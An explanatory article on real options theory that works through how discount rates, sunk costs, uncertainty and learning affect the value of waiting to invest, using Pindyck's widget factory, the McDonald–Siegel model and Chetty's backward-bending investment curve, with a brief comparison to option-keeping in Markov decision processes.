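# Real options theory and how the value of flexibility depends on the discount rate

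## Discount rates, sunk costs and the value of waiting

Real options theory is the branch of economics that studies decisions that are hard to undo, can be delayed, and have uncertain results. The standard example is building a factory; others are drilling an oil field and clearing a forest. The name comes from finance, where a call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. If the share falls, the holder lets the option lapse. A real option is a similar right to take a real action. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, the MIT economist Pindyck (1990) compared a firm that could build a factory to the holder of a call option, with the construction cost corresponding to the fixed price and the finished factory to the share.

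People often summarize real options theory as the claim that waiting and keeping choices open become more valuable as the discount rate falls, but judging that claim takes some arithmetic.

### Present value and sunk cost

A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today, if only because today's dollar could earn interest in the meantime. The discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which a decision maker marks down future payoffs. A payoff of X that arrives in t years has a present value of X/(1 + r)ᵗ, so at 10 percent, $110 next year is worth $100 now. The discount factor, γ = 1/(1 + r), is the weight on a payoff one year away. A patient decision maker has a low r and therefore a γ close to 1. The discount factor is 0.91 at a rate of 10 percent and 0.97 at 3 percent. This small difference compounds over time, so $100 in thirty years is worth under $6 today at 10 percent and about $41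 at 3 percent.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, many writers call γ itself the "discount rate". *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) and lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2020) both use the term this way. A high "discount rate" in this sense means more patience, the opposite of its meaning in economics.

The net present value (NPV) of a project is the present value of its returns minus the present value of its costs. For a project that costs I today and brings in C₀ this year, C₁ next year and so on,

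NPV = −I + C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …

Business schools have long taught a simple rule to go with this formula: invest if the NPV is positive.

Whether the rule works depends a good deal on whether the cost is sunk, meaning that the firm cannot recover it even by going out of business. Money already sunk is irrelevant to what the firm does next, but a cost it has yet to sink is very relevant, as Pindyck (2005) stresses in *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust*. The cost of a steel mill is largely sunk, though less obviously so than the cost of an advertising campaign. The owner could sell the mill to another steel company, but will want to sell when steel is cheap, and the mill is then worth little to any buyer.

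Unlike a sunk cost, a fixed cost such as executives' salaries ends when the firm shuts down. In Pindyck's example, a firm is considering entering a market for two periods. It would earn about 11 in the first period and either 0 or 44 in the second, with equal probability, and the discount rate is zero. The firm can afford a sunk entry cost of at most 33, or just under 17 per period. If it pays a fixed cost instead, it can afford 22 per period, because it can quit before the second payment if the market collapses.

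### The widget factory

Pindyck's 1990 paper contains an example simple enough to check by hand. A widget factory costs $800, all of it sunk, and can be built instantly. It makes one widget a year forever at no running cost. Widgets sell for $100 this year. Next year the price will change to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and then stay there permanently. The discount rate is 10 percent.

Suppose the firm builds now. The expected price is $100 in every year, and a perpetual stream of $100 a year starting today has a present value of $1,100. The NPV is $300, so by the usual rule the firm should go ahead.

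Suppose instead that the firm waits a year and builds only if widgets then sell for $150. A factory that earns $150 a year would then be worth $1,650, which leaves $850 after the cost of building. That outcome has a probability of one half and is a year away, so its present value is 0.5 × 850/1.1, or $386. If the price falls to $50, the factory would be worth only $550, so the firm keeps its $800. Waiting is therefore worth $86 more than building now.

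The $300 figure is correct, but it compares building today only with never building, and the firm can also wait. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1982) treat investing today and investing tomorrow as mutually exclusive projects, so the firm should choose the better one, as any user of the NPV rule would accept. Pindyck reaches the same answer by counting the lost opportunity as a cost. Building today uses up an option worth $386, which raises the full cost of the factory to $1,186, more than the $1,100 it is worth.

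The $86 is the benefit of waiting minus its cost. Waiting costs the firm this year's $100 of revenue, but it also postpones the $800 payment by a year, which saves about $73, so the net cost is $27. The benefit is that the firm avoids paying $800 for a factory that turns out to be worth $550. Avoiding that $250 loss, which has a probability of one half and would come a year from now, is worth $114 today. Subtracting the $27 leaves $86 (the figures are rounded). Both the benefit and the cost depend on the discount rate, which suggests that its effect on the value of waiting is not simple.

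The result does not depend on risk aversion. Pindyck assumes that investors can diversify away the price risk, and he shows that a firm that hedged by selling widgets in advance on a futures market would still do better to wait. The result also holds when the high price is much more likely than the low one. With the cost at $800, waiting is better until the probability of the high price reaches about 88 percent.

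### What the gain from waiting requires

A firm can gain by waiting for news only if the investment is at least partly irreversible, there is uncertainty that time will resolve, and the firm is able to delay. Removing these conditions from the widget factory example one at a time shows what each contributes.

| Version of the example | Build now | Wait a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $300 | $386 | Wait |
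| Price certain to stay at $100 | $300 | $273 | Build |
| Price uncertain, but a year's wait reveals nothing | $300 | $273 | Build |
| Full $800 refund available next year | $414 | $386 | Build |
| Now or never | $300 | none | Build |

The third row is easy to overlook, but uncertainty alone gives a firm no reason to wait if it will know no more next year than it does today. For this reason, OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, makes learning a separate requirement. The last row covers firms with an expiring patent or mineral lease, or with a rival about to enter a market that has room for only one firm.

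In the refund row, the firm can build at once, collect $100, and return the factory if the price drops. Irreversibility is a matter of degree here, and any refund above about $740 would make building now the better choice.

Davis and Cairns (2015), in *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”*, dispute the standard textbook by Dixit and Pindyck, which treats the NPV rule as correct for reversible investments. They show that if a firm can undo an investment at no loss and repeat it at will, it should ignore NPV and compare today's revenue with today's cost of tying up the capital, meaning interest plus depreciation. Suppose the widget factory comes with a full refund, and this year's price is $60 instead of $100, with next year's prices unchanged. The NPV of building is $260, but holding the factory for a year costs $73 in interest and brings in $60, so the firm should wait. It should wait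 even if it already knows next year's price, so the reason for the delay is not to gain information. The three conditions apply only to gains from information, and a firm can have other reasons to delay.

The option to wait can have value even when the discount rate is zero, though the rate affects how large that value is. In Pindyck's market-entry example, the discount rate is zero and the sunk cost is 33. Entering at once has an NPV of zero, while an entrant who can wait to see whether the market survives expects to gain between 5 and 6.

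### Total value, flexibility and threshold

Much of the confusion about discount rates and options comes from running together three quantities.

One is the total value of holding the option. For the widget factory, this is $386, the most a buyer should pay for the right to build now or next year.

The value of flexibility is smaller, at $86. This is how much the ability to decide later adds, compared with having to decide now or never. In *Real Options*, a primer on the subject, Trigeorgis defines a project's "expanded" NPV as its ordinary NPV plus the value of the options that come with it. Here the expanded NPV is $386, the sum of $300 and $86.

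The investment threshold is the ratio of value to cost that a project must reach before investing at once is better than waiting. Pindyck finds that the firm would be indifferent between building and waiting if the factory, which is worth $1,100, cost $642, so the threshold is about 1.7 times cost. At a cost of $800 the ratio is under 1.4, so the firm waits. If next year's price were always either 50% above or 50% below today's, today's price would have to reach about $125 before an $800 factory was worth building at once.

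An option's total value can rise while the value of being able to wait falls, even when the discount rate is constant. In the 2005 paper, Pindyck considers a factory that costs $100 million and whose value fluctuates continually, by about 20 percent a year. When the factory is worth exactly $100 million, building it yields no net gain, yet the option is worth about $25 million, all of which comes from being able to wait. When the factory's value reaches $200 million, the threshold at which the firm builds immediately, the option is worth $100 million, none of which comes from being able to wait.

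Lowering the discount rate slightly from 10 percent in the widget example raises the total value and the threshold but reduces the value of flexibility on the $800 factory. Whether a lower rate makes the option more valuable is therefore a separate question from whether it makes waiting worthwhile. The effect of the rate also depends on what else stays constant. McDonald and Siegel find that a higher rate reduces both the total value and the threshold if the project's expected growth stays constant. Pindyck finds that it increases both if the payout rate stays constant. The payout rate is the return an investor forgoes by holding the option instead of the project.

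The terminology is confusing. Environmental economists use "quasi-option value" for the gain from postponing an irreversible act until more is known. They tend to use "option value" for the gap between what people would pay in advance for an uncertain benefit and the benefit they can expect on average. The OECD chapter distinguishes these terms in its opening pages.

### Patience in a Markov decision process

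Computer scientists model choice over time as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, the actions an agent can take in each state, the probability that each action leads to each other state, and a reward function that assigns a number to every state. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next. At each step the agent collects the reward of its current state and chooses an action. A reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ, and the agent tries to maximize the expected sum of weighted rewards. For example, suppose an agent owns a vacant lot and can leave it vacant, build offices or lay out a park. The offices and the park are both permanent. The rewards per step are 1 for the lot, 3 for the offices and 2 for the park, and γ is 0.9. Leaving the lot vacant forever is worth 10, moving to the park at the first opportunity is worth 19, and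 moving to the offices is worth 28, so the agent builds the offices immediately.

This agent knows its rewards and has nothing to learn, so being able to decide later is worth nothing to it. By the economists' account, it has no reason to keep the lot vacant. But the vacant lot is the only state from which the agent can reach all three. An outsider who did not know the rewards could reasonably guess that the agent would do well there, since it could go on to whichever state gives it the most reward. Turner and colleagues build on this idea to prove that, in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available.

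Options matter in both models, but the unknown for the firm is next year's price, while the unknown in the theorems is the agent's goal. Does patience make an agent keep its options open? If so, is this because the agent expects to learn something or because of where its goals are likely to lie?

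## Formulas for when to make an irreversible investment

In the widget example, the price changes only once, so the firm has only two dates to compare. The value of most projects keeps fluctuating, and a firm that waits today faces the same choice again tomorrow. This is an optimal stopping problem, where the only choice is when to end a process and take the payoff available at that time. McDonald and Siegel solved it for a project whose value fluctuates indefinitely, and their formula shows how the discount rate affects the decision.

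### The McDonald–Siegel model

A firm can pay a fixed, sunk cost I at any time to receive a finished project worth V. V is a present value, the price a buyer would pay today for the project's future cash flows. The firm knows the current V but not its future values, and the opportunity never expires.

McDonald and Siegel assume that V follows geometric Brownian motion, a process that finance often uses for share prices. Over a short time dt, V changes by

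dV = αV dt + σV dz.

The term αV dt is steady growth at the expected rate α. The term σV dz is noise, and the volatility σ sets its scale. Each dz is a random draw from a bell curve with mean zero and variance dt, independent of all earlier draws. Both terms are proportional to V, so the same draw changes the value of a $200 million project by twice as many dollars as that of a $100 million one. With α = 0 and σ = 0.2, a project worth $100 million today has about a two-in-three chance of being worth between $80 million and $120 million in a year. The range of likely values widens with the square root of time.

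Let F(V) be the value of the option to invest. Time is continuous, so a payoff t years away has weight e⁻ʳᵗ, which is almost the same as 1/(1 + r)ᵗ at low rates. The option pays nothing while the firm waits, so the holder's entire return is the option's expected rise in value. That return must equal rF per year, which gives the Bellman equation:

rF = αV F′(V) + ½σ²V² F″(V).

The F′ term is the gain from V's expected growth, and the F″ term is the gain from uncertainty. F curves upward because the holder can decline to invest after a fall in V, so a rise in V adds more to the option's value than an equal fall takes away. Larger swings in V therefore raise the option's value on average. Pindyck derives the equation using Itô's lemma, the rule for differentiating functions of a random process.

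Let H be the project value at which the firm should invest, so that H/I is the investment threshold. Three boundary conditions determine F and H:

F(0) = 0, F(H) = H − I, F′(H) = 1.

A project worth nothing stays worthless under this process, so an option on it is worthless too. When the firm invests at H, it gives up the option and receives H − I. The condition F′(H) = 1, known as smooth pasting, requires the option's value to meet the line V − I without a kink. With a kink, the firm could do better by investing at a different project value.

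Functions of the form AVᵝ satisfy the Bellman equation if β solves

½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ − r = 0.

This quadratic has one negative and one positive root. The condition F(0) = 0 rules out the negative one, which leaves

β = ½ − α/σ² + √[(α/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ²].

This root is greater than 1 whenever r exceeds α. The other two boundary conditions then give

H = I × β/(β − 1), and F(V) = (H − I)(V/H)ᵝ for V below H.

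The threshold is therefore β/(β − 1) times cost. The NPV rule would have the firm invest at one times cost.

*A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment* (Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal, 1997) gives a simpler derivation. The firm picks a target H and invests when V first reaches it. A higher target brings a larger gain, H − I, but the gain arrives later and may never arrive. Under geometric Brownian motion, a dollar payable when V first reaches H is worth (V/H)ᵝ today, so the firm should choose H to maximize (H − I)(V/H)ᵝ.

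For example, let r = 4 percent, α = 0 and σ = 0.2, which makes β exactly 2, and let V and I both equal 1. Investing when V reaches 1.5 gives a gain of 0.5 with a weight of 0.44, worth 0.22 today. Waiting until V reaches 3 gives a gain of 2 with a weight of 0.11, also worth 0.22. The best target is 2, which gives a gain worth 0.25 today. These are the same proportions as in Pindyck's $100 million factory.

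Dixit and colleagues compare the problem to that of a monopolist, who can raise the profit on each sale only by selling less. The exponent β corresponds to the elasticity of demand: raising the target by 1 percent reduces the weight on the gain by about β percent. A constant β is a special feature of geometric Brownian motion. If V tends to return to a normal level, high targets become harder to reach. In one of their examples, at a target of twice the normal level, the elasticity is 2.16 without this tendency and 8.54 with it.

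### Thresholds at 2 and 5 percent

McDonald and Siegel computed thresholds and option values for a range of cases, including these for a project with no expected growth. Thresholds are multiples of cost, and option values, which assume V = I, are fractions of cost.

| Variance of V's growth rate (σ²) | Threshold, r = 5% | Threshold, r = 2% | Option value, r = 5% | Option value, r = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
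| 0.02 | 1.56 | 2.00 | 0.162 | 0.250 |
| 0.04 | 1.86 | 2.62 | 0.225 | 0.341 |
| 0.10 | 2.62 | 4.27 | 0.341 | 0.491 |

The NPV of investing immediately is zero in every row, so each option value comes entirely from flexibility. The variances are not extreme, since McDonald and Siegel put the variance of the US stock market at 0.04. Even at half that variance, a firm with a 2 percent rate should wait until the project is worth twice its cost.

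With no growth, the quadratic reduces to β(β − 1) = 2r/σ², so β depends only on the ratio of the discount rate to the variance. Halving the rate has the same effect as doubling the variance, which is why 2.62 appears twice in the table.

The discount rate matters much less if V is likely to shrink, as it might when competitors are about to enter the market. With a variance of 0.04 and V falling by 5 percent a year on average, the threshold is 1.32 at a 5 percent rate and 1.36 at 2 percent. If V falls by 25 percent a year, the threshold is 1.08 at both rates, because the project loses value so quickly that a difference of a few percentage points in the rate hardly affects the decision.

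Expected growth is a reason to wait even when there is nothing to learn. If σ = 0 and α is positive, the best threshold is r/(r − α). A project whose value is certain to grow at 2 percent a year has a threshold of 2 at a discount rate of 4 percent, and 3 at a discount rate of 3 percent. If growth and uncertainty are both zero, the threshold is 1, as under the NPV rule. Examples with α = 0 therefore isolate the gain from waiting for news.

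### Holding growth or the payout rate fixed

These comparisons keep the growth rate α fixed as r changes. The payout rate δ, which the firm forgoes by waiting, equals r − α, so either δ or α must fall when r falls. The result reverses if α falls instead of δ. The formulas give the following values for σ = 0.2, again for an option on a project with zero NPV.

| Case | r | α | δ | β | Threshold | Option value |
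|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4% | 0% | 4% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| Lower rate, growth fixed | 2% | 0% | 2% | 1.62 | 2.62 | 0.34 |
| Lower rate, payout fixed | 2% | −2% | 4% | 2.41 | 1.71 | 0.19 |

To see why, take a project that costs $100 million and has reached a value of $200 million. Waiting forgoes the payout, δV, but lets the firm earn interest, rI, on the money it has not yet spent. At the starting point the firm forgoes $8 million a year and earns $4 million. The net cost of $4 million equals the benefit of being able to back out if V falls, so the firm is indifferent between investing and waiting.

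When r drops to 2 percent and growth stays fixed, a firm that waits forgoes $4 million a year and earns $2 million. Waiting costs only $2 million a year net, so the firm holds out for a higher value. If the payout stays fixed instead, the firm still forgoes $8 million but earns only $2 million. The net cost of waiting rises to $6 million, and the firm invests sooner.

Pindyck explains the fixed-payout case in terms of present values. A lower rate raises the present value of a cost the firm will pay later, but it doesn't change the present value of the project the firm will receive, because that depends on δ. Waiting therefore becomes less attractive.

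These directions do not depend on the numbers chosen. The left side of the quadratic is increasing at β. Reducing r by a small amount ε with α fixed raises the left side by ε, so β must fall toward 1 and the threshold rises. If δ is fixed instead, α also falls by ε, which subtracts βε from the left side. The net change, −(β − 1)ε, is negative, so β rises and the threshold falls. McDonald (1998) points out in *Real Options and Rules of Thumb in Capital Budgeting* that the option's value always moves in the same direction as the threshold.

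McDonald and Siegel knew that their result was the opposite of the usual one for stock options. Option-pricing models hold the dividend rate fixed, so when the interest rate rises, the stock's expected total return rises with it. To do the same, they would have had to assume that projects grow faster when interest rates rise, which they considered "less interesting" than letting the payout rate change.

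One of their own examples supplies a better justification than this brief one. In it, a monopolist's project grows in value because demand for its product grows. They calculate α from the growth and volatility of demand and from the firm's demand and production conditions. The interest rate is not part of the calculation, and a change in it gives customers no reason to want more of the product.

The fixed-payout convention suits an asset whose price must adjust to give investors the going rate of return. Pindyck's example is an apartment building, which earns a return through rent and appreciation. If rent stays at 4 percent of the building's price while the required return falls from 4 to 2 percent, investors must expect the price to fall by 2 percent a year.

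Fixed growth is the more natural assumption for a question about patience. Suppose an owner plans to finish a project and sell it at the market price V. If the owner becomes more patient, r falls in the owner's calculation but the market price and its growth stay the same, so the owner should hold out for a higher price. A change in market interest rates, by contrast, also changes V. McDonald and Siegel set this effect aside, though it can reverse their result. In *On an Irreversible Investment Problem with Two-Factor Uncertainty* (2021), a higher rate delays investment by reducing the value of the project.

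A lower threshold also does not necessarily make investment more likely. In the fixed-payout case, cutting the rate from 4 to 2 percent lowers the threshold from 2.00 to 1.71, but it also makes V shrink by 2 percent a year on average. The chance of ever reaching the threshold falls from 50 to 34 percent if V starts equal to I, but rises from 85 to 99 percent if V starts at 1.7 times I. *Real options and the perverse effect of interest rates on investment timing* (Gutiérrez, 2021) finds a similar pattern in the expected time until investment. A higher interest rate favors investment when V starts far from the threshold, and the direction of the effect depends on which parameters the analyst takes as given.

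### When the discount rate falls to the growth rate

As r falls toward α, the payout rate approaches zero, β approaches 1, and the threshold grows without limit. With no growth and σ = 0.2, the threshold is 3.7 times the cost of investing at a discount rate of 1 percent and about 22 times the cost at 0.1 percent. The option on a zero-NPV project is worth 45 percent of the cost at the 1 percent rate and 82 percent at the 0.1 percent rate. In the limit, the option is worth as much as the project, and the investor never invests.

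The case in which r and α are both zero shows why. The chance that V will ever reach a target H is then V/H. If V and I both equal 1, a target of 2 gives an even chance of gaining 1, which is worth 0.5. A target of 10 gives a one-in-ten chance of gaining 9, which is worth 0.9, and a target of 100 is worth 0.99. Since delay does not reduce the value of a gain, a higher target is always better and there is no best one.

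The same result holds for shares. A call option with no expiry date on a share that pays no dividends is worth as much as the share, and its holder should never exercise it. By waiting, the holder misses no dividends and can postpone paying the exercise price forever. *Perpetual American vanilla option pricing under single regime change risk* (2008) shows that this remains true even if the share's volatility changes.

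McDonald and Siegel's 1982 working paper states that a firm will invest immediately if the project's growth rate, α, exceeds the discount rate, r. Pindyck states that the firm will never invest, and simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose the firm commits to investing after t years whatever happens. The expected present value of the project it receives equals V, the project's value today, when α = r, and exceeds V when α > r. The present value of the cost falls as t increases, so the firm always does better by waiting longer.

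In practice, an investor close to this limit would lose little by investing at a high but finite value. In the zero-rate example, a target of 10 captures 90 percent of the maximum. McDonald finds that, in general, the more valuable the option, the less an investor loses by choosing the wrong threshold. A lower discount rate makes waiting more valuable, so the exact threshold matters less. In McDonald's example, projects have no expected growth and a volatility of 30 percent, and the risk-free interest rate is 8 percent. For a project with a discount rate of 12 percent, the best threshold is 1.63, and any threshold from 1.35 to 2.12 captures at least 90 percent of the option's value. For a project with a discount rate of 5 percent, the best threshold is 2.96, and the range is 1.91 to 5.52.

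### The risk of losing the opportunity

An opportunity may disappear while a firm waits, perhaps because a rival brings out a better product. McDonald and Siegel represent this as a constant yearly risk λ that V will suddenly drop to zero, independent of its ordinary fluctuations. The chance that the opportunity survives for t years is e^(−λt). Multiplying by the discount weight e^(−rt) gives e^(−(r + λ)t), so the firm should account for this risk by raising its discount rate from r to r + λ. In this calculation, α is V's growth rate while the opportunity survives.

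In McDonald and Siegel's table for a variance of 0.02, adding a 3 percent risk of loss to a 2 percent discount rate lowers the threshold from 2.00 to 1.56, the same threshold as for a firm that discounts at 5 percent and faces no risk of loss.

A large risk of losing the opportunity can make the discount rate almost irrelevant to the threshold. Suppose the opportunity has a 20 percent yearly risk of disappearing, so it lasts five years on average. With r = 4 percent, α = 0 and σ = 0.2, this risk lowers the threshold from 2.00 to 1.33. Cutting r to 2 percent then raises it only to 1.35, whereas without the risk the same cut would raise it from 2.00 to 2.62. Even at a discount rate of zero the threshold is just 1.37, so a perfectly patient investor would still invest once the project reached it.

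Here too the result for stock options is the opposite. McDonald and Siegel cite the economist Robert Merton's finding that a risk of complete ruin makes a call option on a share more valuable. For a given share price and dividend rate, investors accept the risk of ruin only if the share grows faster while the company survives. The holder of a call benefits from this growth and can lose no more than the option. In the formulas, the risk raises r but leaves δ unchanged. If both start at 4 percent and σ = 0.2, a 2 percent risk of ruin raises the threshold from 2.00 to 2.37. For a real project whose growth rate does not adjust, the risk raises both r and δ, and the threshold falls to 1.77.

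### Risk premiums

The formulas so far use one discount rate to calculate both the interest earned by postponing the cost and the payout forgone by not owning the project. McDonald uses a separate rate for each. The risk-free interest rate applies to the cost, which is certain. Investors may require a higher return on the project because it is risky, and the payout rate δ is that required return minus the project's growth rate. In the quadratic for β, r is then the risk-free rate, and r − δ replaces α.

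Pindyck reaches the same equation by combining the option with a short position in the project, or in traded assets that move exactly with it. He sizes the short position so that the risks cancel, so the combination must earn the risk-free rate. This method requires no assumption about anyone's attitude to risk, but it works only if suitable assets exist. They may not exist for a new product unlike anything on the market. Pindyck notes that in this case no theory determines the correct discount rate without further assumptions about preferences.

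The effect of a lower discount rate depends on whether the risk-free rate or the risk premium has fallen. For a project with 2 percent growth, σ = 0.2, a risk-free rate of 4 percent and a risk premium of 2 percent, the required return is 6 percent, the payout rate is 4 percent and the threshold is 2.00.

| Change | Risk-free rate | Risk premium | Payout rate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2.00 |
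| Risk-free rate falls, premium unchanged | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2.62 |
| Risk-free rate falls, premium rises to offset it | 2% | 4% | 4% | 1.71 |
| Premium disappears | 4% | 0% | 2% | 3.41 |

The offsetting rise in the premium has the same effect as holding the payout rate fixed, even though the project's growth stays the same. McDonald and Siegel warn that a change in the risk-free rate may well change the premium, and that the direction of the effect on the option depends on how the project's value moves with the stock market.

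Risk premiums also complicate the effect of volatility. In the capital asset pricing model, a standard theory of risk and return, the premium is proportional to an asset's volatility multiplied by its correlation with the market. If the correlation is positive and constant, greater volatility raises the required return and hence the payout rate, which counteracts the usual gain from uncertainty. Lund and Nymoen (2014), in *Comparative statics for real options on oil*, tested both assumptions on crude oil prices and the S&P 500 from 1993 to 2008. They found that the correlation was not positive and that it changed with the volatility of oil.

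Some owners cannot hedge the risk of their project. McDonald and Siegel assume that investors demand compensation only for risks shared with the wider market. *Getting real with real options* drops this assumption and finds that the threshold falls as an investor becomes more averse to risk. For an extremely risk-averse investor, it falls to the cost of the project, as under the NPV rule, because a possible future gain that the investor cannot hedge is worth nothing to them. Investors can therefore disagree about waiting even when they expect the same cash flows. Alexander, Chen and Ward (2021), in *Risk-Adjusted Valuation for Real Option Decisions*, model such disagreements by having each investor discount a project's cash flows at a personal rate that reflects both the cost of capital and attitude to risk. In their model, the option has value only to investors whose required return differs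 from the market's.

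## Why lower interest rates can also bring investment forward

The McDonald–Siegel formula holds a project's value, V, fixed when the firm becomes more patient, which suits an owner who plans to sell the finished project. A firm that plans to run the project values it by discounting its cash flows, and if those cash flows are fixed, a lower discount rate raises V. A more patient firm is less concerned about delayed profits, which favors waiting, but its project is also worth more, which favors investing sooner. Which effect is stronger depends largely on what the firm loses by waiting.

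### The widget factory at other rates

Pindyck's widget factory costs $800 and earns $100 this year, then either $150 or $50 a year forever. Pindyck used a discount rate of 10 percent. At any discount rate r, building now has an NPV of 100/r − 700, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an NPV of 75/r − 400/(1 + r).

| Discount rate | Build now | Wait a year | Value of flexibility |
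|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$200 | $42 | $42 |
| 14.3% | $0 | $175 | $175 |
| 12% | $133 | $268 | $135 |
| 10% | $300 | $386 | $86 |
| 8% | $550 | $567 | $17 |
| 7% | $729 | $698 | $0 |
| 5% | $1,300 | $1,238 | $0 |

Waiting and building are equally good at about 7.6 percent, and at any lower rate the firm should build at once. Below 6.7 percent, the factory is worth more than it costs even if the price falls. At 5 percent, for example, a factory that earns $50 a year is worth $1,050, which exceeds its $800 cost. News about the price can't change the firm's decision, so waiting loses $100 of revenue and saves only $38 by delaying the $800 payment for one year.

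As the discount rate falls from 14.3 to 7.6 percent, flexibility loses value for two reasons. First, the loss the firm could avoid by waiting gets smaller. After a fall in price, the factory is worth $467 at 12 percent and $675 at 8 percent, so the chance to avoid building it is worth $149 today at 12 percent but only $58 at 8 percent. Second, postponing the $800 payment saves less interest, so the net cost of waiting rises from $14 at 12 percent to $41 at 8 percent.

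At discount rates above 14.3 percent, building now would lose money, so a firm that had to decide now or never would not build. Flexibility is then worth whatever the firm can gain by building after a price rise. That value falls as the rate rises, reversing the pattern at lower rates, and reaches zero at about 23 percent.

The investment threshold still behaves as it does in the McDonald–Siegel model with growth fixed, rising from 1.68 times cost when the rate is 12 percent to 1.76 at 8 percent and 1.83 at 5 percent. But the factory's value rises faster, from 1.17 times cost to 1.69 and then 2.63, and overtakes the threshold. If the price of widgets rose or fell by 50 percent every year, the price at which the firm should build at once would fall from $144 at 12 percent to $104 at 8 percent and $70 at 5 percent.

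The same is true when prices never stop fluctuating. Suppose a project has no running costs and its yearly cash flow P follows geometric Brownian motion with growth α. Its value is then P/(r − α). Combining this with the McDonald–Siegel threshold gives the cash flow at which the firm should invest:

P* = (r − α) × I × β/(β − 1) = β(α + ½σ²β) × I.

With growth fixed, a lower rate reduces β and therefore always reduces P*, even though it raises the threshold. The figures below are for a project that costs $100 million, with no expected growth and σ = 0.2.

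| Discount rate | Threshold (multiple of cost) | Cash flow that triggers investment | Cash flow at which NPV is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.0 | $8.0 million | $4.0 million |
| 2% | 2.6 | $5.2 million | $2.0 million |
| 1% | 3.7 | $3.7 million | $1.0 million |
| 0.1% | 22 | $2.2 million | $0.1 million |

As the rate approaches zero, the threshold and the value of any given cash flow both grow without limit, and the trigger approaches $2 million a year. Even an extremely patient firm therefore invests once the project's cash flow exceeds about 2 percent of cost. Its patience still makes it more cautious than a firm following the NPV rule, which would accept almost any positive cash flow at a rate near zero.

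Pindyck finds that the price and the value at which a firm should invest also move in opposite directions when growth slows and the discount rate stays the same. In his example, a factory costs $100 to build and $10 per unit to run. Raising the payout rate from 4 to 8 percent increases the price at which the firm should build from $23.80 to $29.20, but lowers the factory's value at that point.

### Chetty's model of learning

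Chetty (2004), in *Interest Rates and Backward-Bending Investment*, reaches a different conclusion about low rates. He models a firm that can build a plant now or next period, for example to make a new drug it has patented. In his main numerical example, the plant costs 100. One period after the firm builds it, the plant brings in revenue worth 140 if demand is strong or 80 if demand is weak. The firm believes demand is strong with probability λ.

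If the firm waits, it receives a signal about demand, such as a research result, and updates λ by Bayes' rule. It then builds if its expected profit is positive. The signal may be misleading, so let a be the probability that the firm goes on to build when demand is strong, and b the probability that it builds when demand is weak. The values of the two choices are

Now: λ(140/(1 + r) − 100) + (1 − λ)(80/(1 + r) − 100)

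Wait: [λa(140/(1 + r) − 100) + (1 − λ)b(80/(1 + r) − 100)]/(1 + r).

The only benefit of waiting is a smaller chance of building an unprofitable plant. The drawbacks are a one-period delay and the risk of turning down a good project.

Chetty defines g, the growth in expected profit from waiting, as the expression in square brackets divided by the value of investing now, minus 1. The firm should invest now if the investment's NPV is positive and g is less than r. He compares this to the rule that an owner should cut down a growing tree once its growth rate falls below the interest rate.

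The rule is easy to check with a perfect signal, where a = 1 and b = 0. The table shows a firm that is 95 percent sure of strong demand.

| Interest rate | Expected profit now | Expected profit next period | Growth, g | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34.3 | 35.4 | 3.1% | Wait |
| 10% | 24.5 | 25.9 | 5.6% | Invest |
| 30% | 5.4 | 7.3 | 35.7% | Wait |

This firm invests at once if the rate is between 3.5 and 28.5 percent. At lower rates it waits, because the small gain from avoiding a mistake outweighs the interest lost. At higher rates it also waits, because its expected profit from investing now is so small that avoiding a 5 percent chance of failure is worth the delay. Above 37 percent, investing now has a negative NPV.

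To model the whole economy, Chetty assumes many firms that differ only in their confidence, λ. At any interest rate, firms above a threshold invest and the rest wait. With a perfect signal, the threshold is 100 percent at a zero rate, 94 percent at a rate of 5 percent, 91 percent at 13 percent and 96 percent at 30 percent. At 40 percent no firm invests, because even strong demand would only just cover the cost. If firms' beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share that invests immediately rises from zero to almost 9 percent and then returns to zero as the interest rate rises.

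Chetty proves that, for all parameter values, investment rises to a single peak and then falls as the interest rate increases. He calls the curve "backward-bending" because economists usually put the interest rate on the vertical axis. The published version, *Interest Rates, Irreversibility, and Backward-Bending Investment* (2007), contains the same result.

The signal's quality affects how far the rising part of the curve extends. If the signal is useless, firms have no reason to wait, and investment falls steadily as the rate rises, as in textbook models. In Chetty's simulation the signal is noisy, and firms as little as 73 percent sure of success will invest immediately at some interest rate. He shows that if the loss from weak demand is large enough, a more informative signal moves the curve's peak to a higher rate. A rate increase is therefore most likely to stimulate investment where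 firms have a lot to learn, as in high-tech start-ups.

A lower rate makes every firm in the model more valuable, including those that respond by waiting.

### Postponed and forfeited revenue

At low rates, Chetty's firms wait, while the widget firm builds. If Chetty's firm delays building, it earns the same revenue later. At a zero interest rate it loses nothing by waiting, so any useful information is worth waiting for. If the widget firm waits, it permanently loses this year's $100, because a factory that opens next year earns the same from then on as one built now.

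To isolate this difference, suppose the widget factory earns revenue for only fifteen years and the discount rate is zero. Suppose first that the factory wears out fifteen years after it opens. Building now costs $800 and yields an expected $1,500, a gain of $700. If the firm waits and the price rises, it earns $150 a year for the full fifteen years and gains $1,450. If the price falls, it doesn't build. Waiting is therefore worth an expected $725, more than the $700 from building now, so the firm waits.

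Suppose instead that the factory is durable but a patent expires fifteen years from today. Building now is still worth $700. A firm that waits has only fourteen years of sales left, so its gain after a price rise is $1,300 and waiting is worth $650. The firm therefore builds at once, and would do so at any discount rate up to about 1.8 percent.

Many real delays involve some of each. Chetty acknowledges that his model leaves out costs such as research spending and profits lost to competitors. He also acknowledges that investment would not drop to zero at a zero interest rate, because some investment, such as replacing worn-out machines, involves almost no learning. He argues that the curve keeps its rising part as long as the other costs of delay are small compared with what the firm could gain by waiting.

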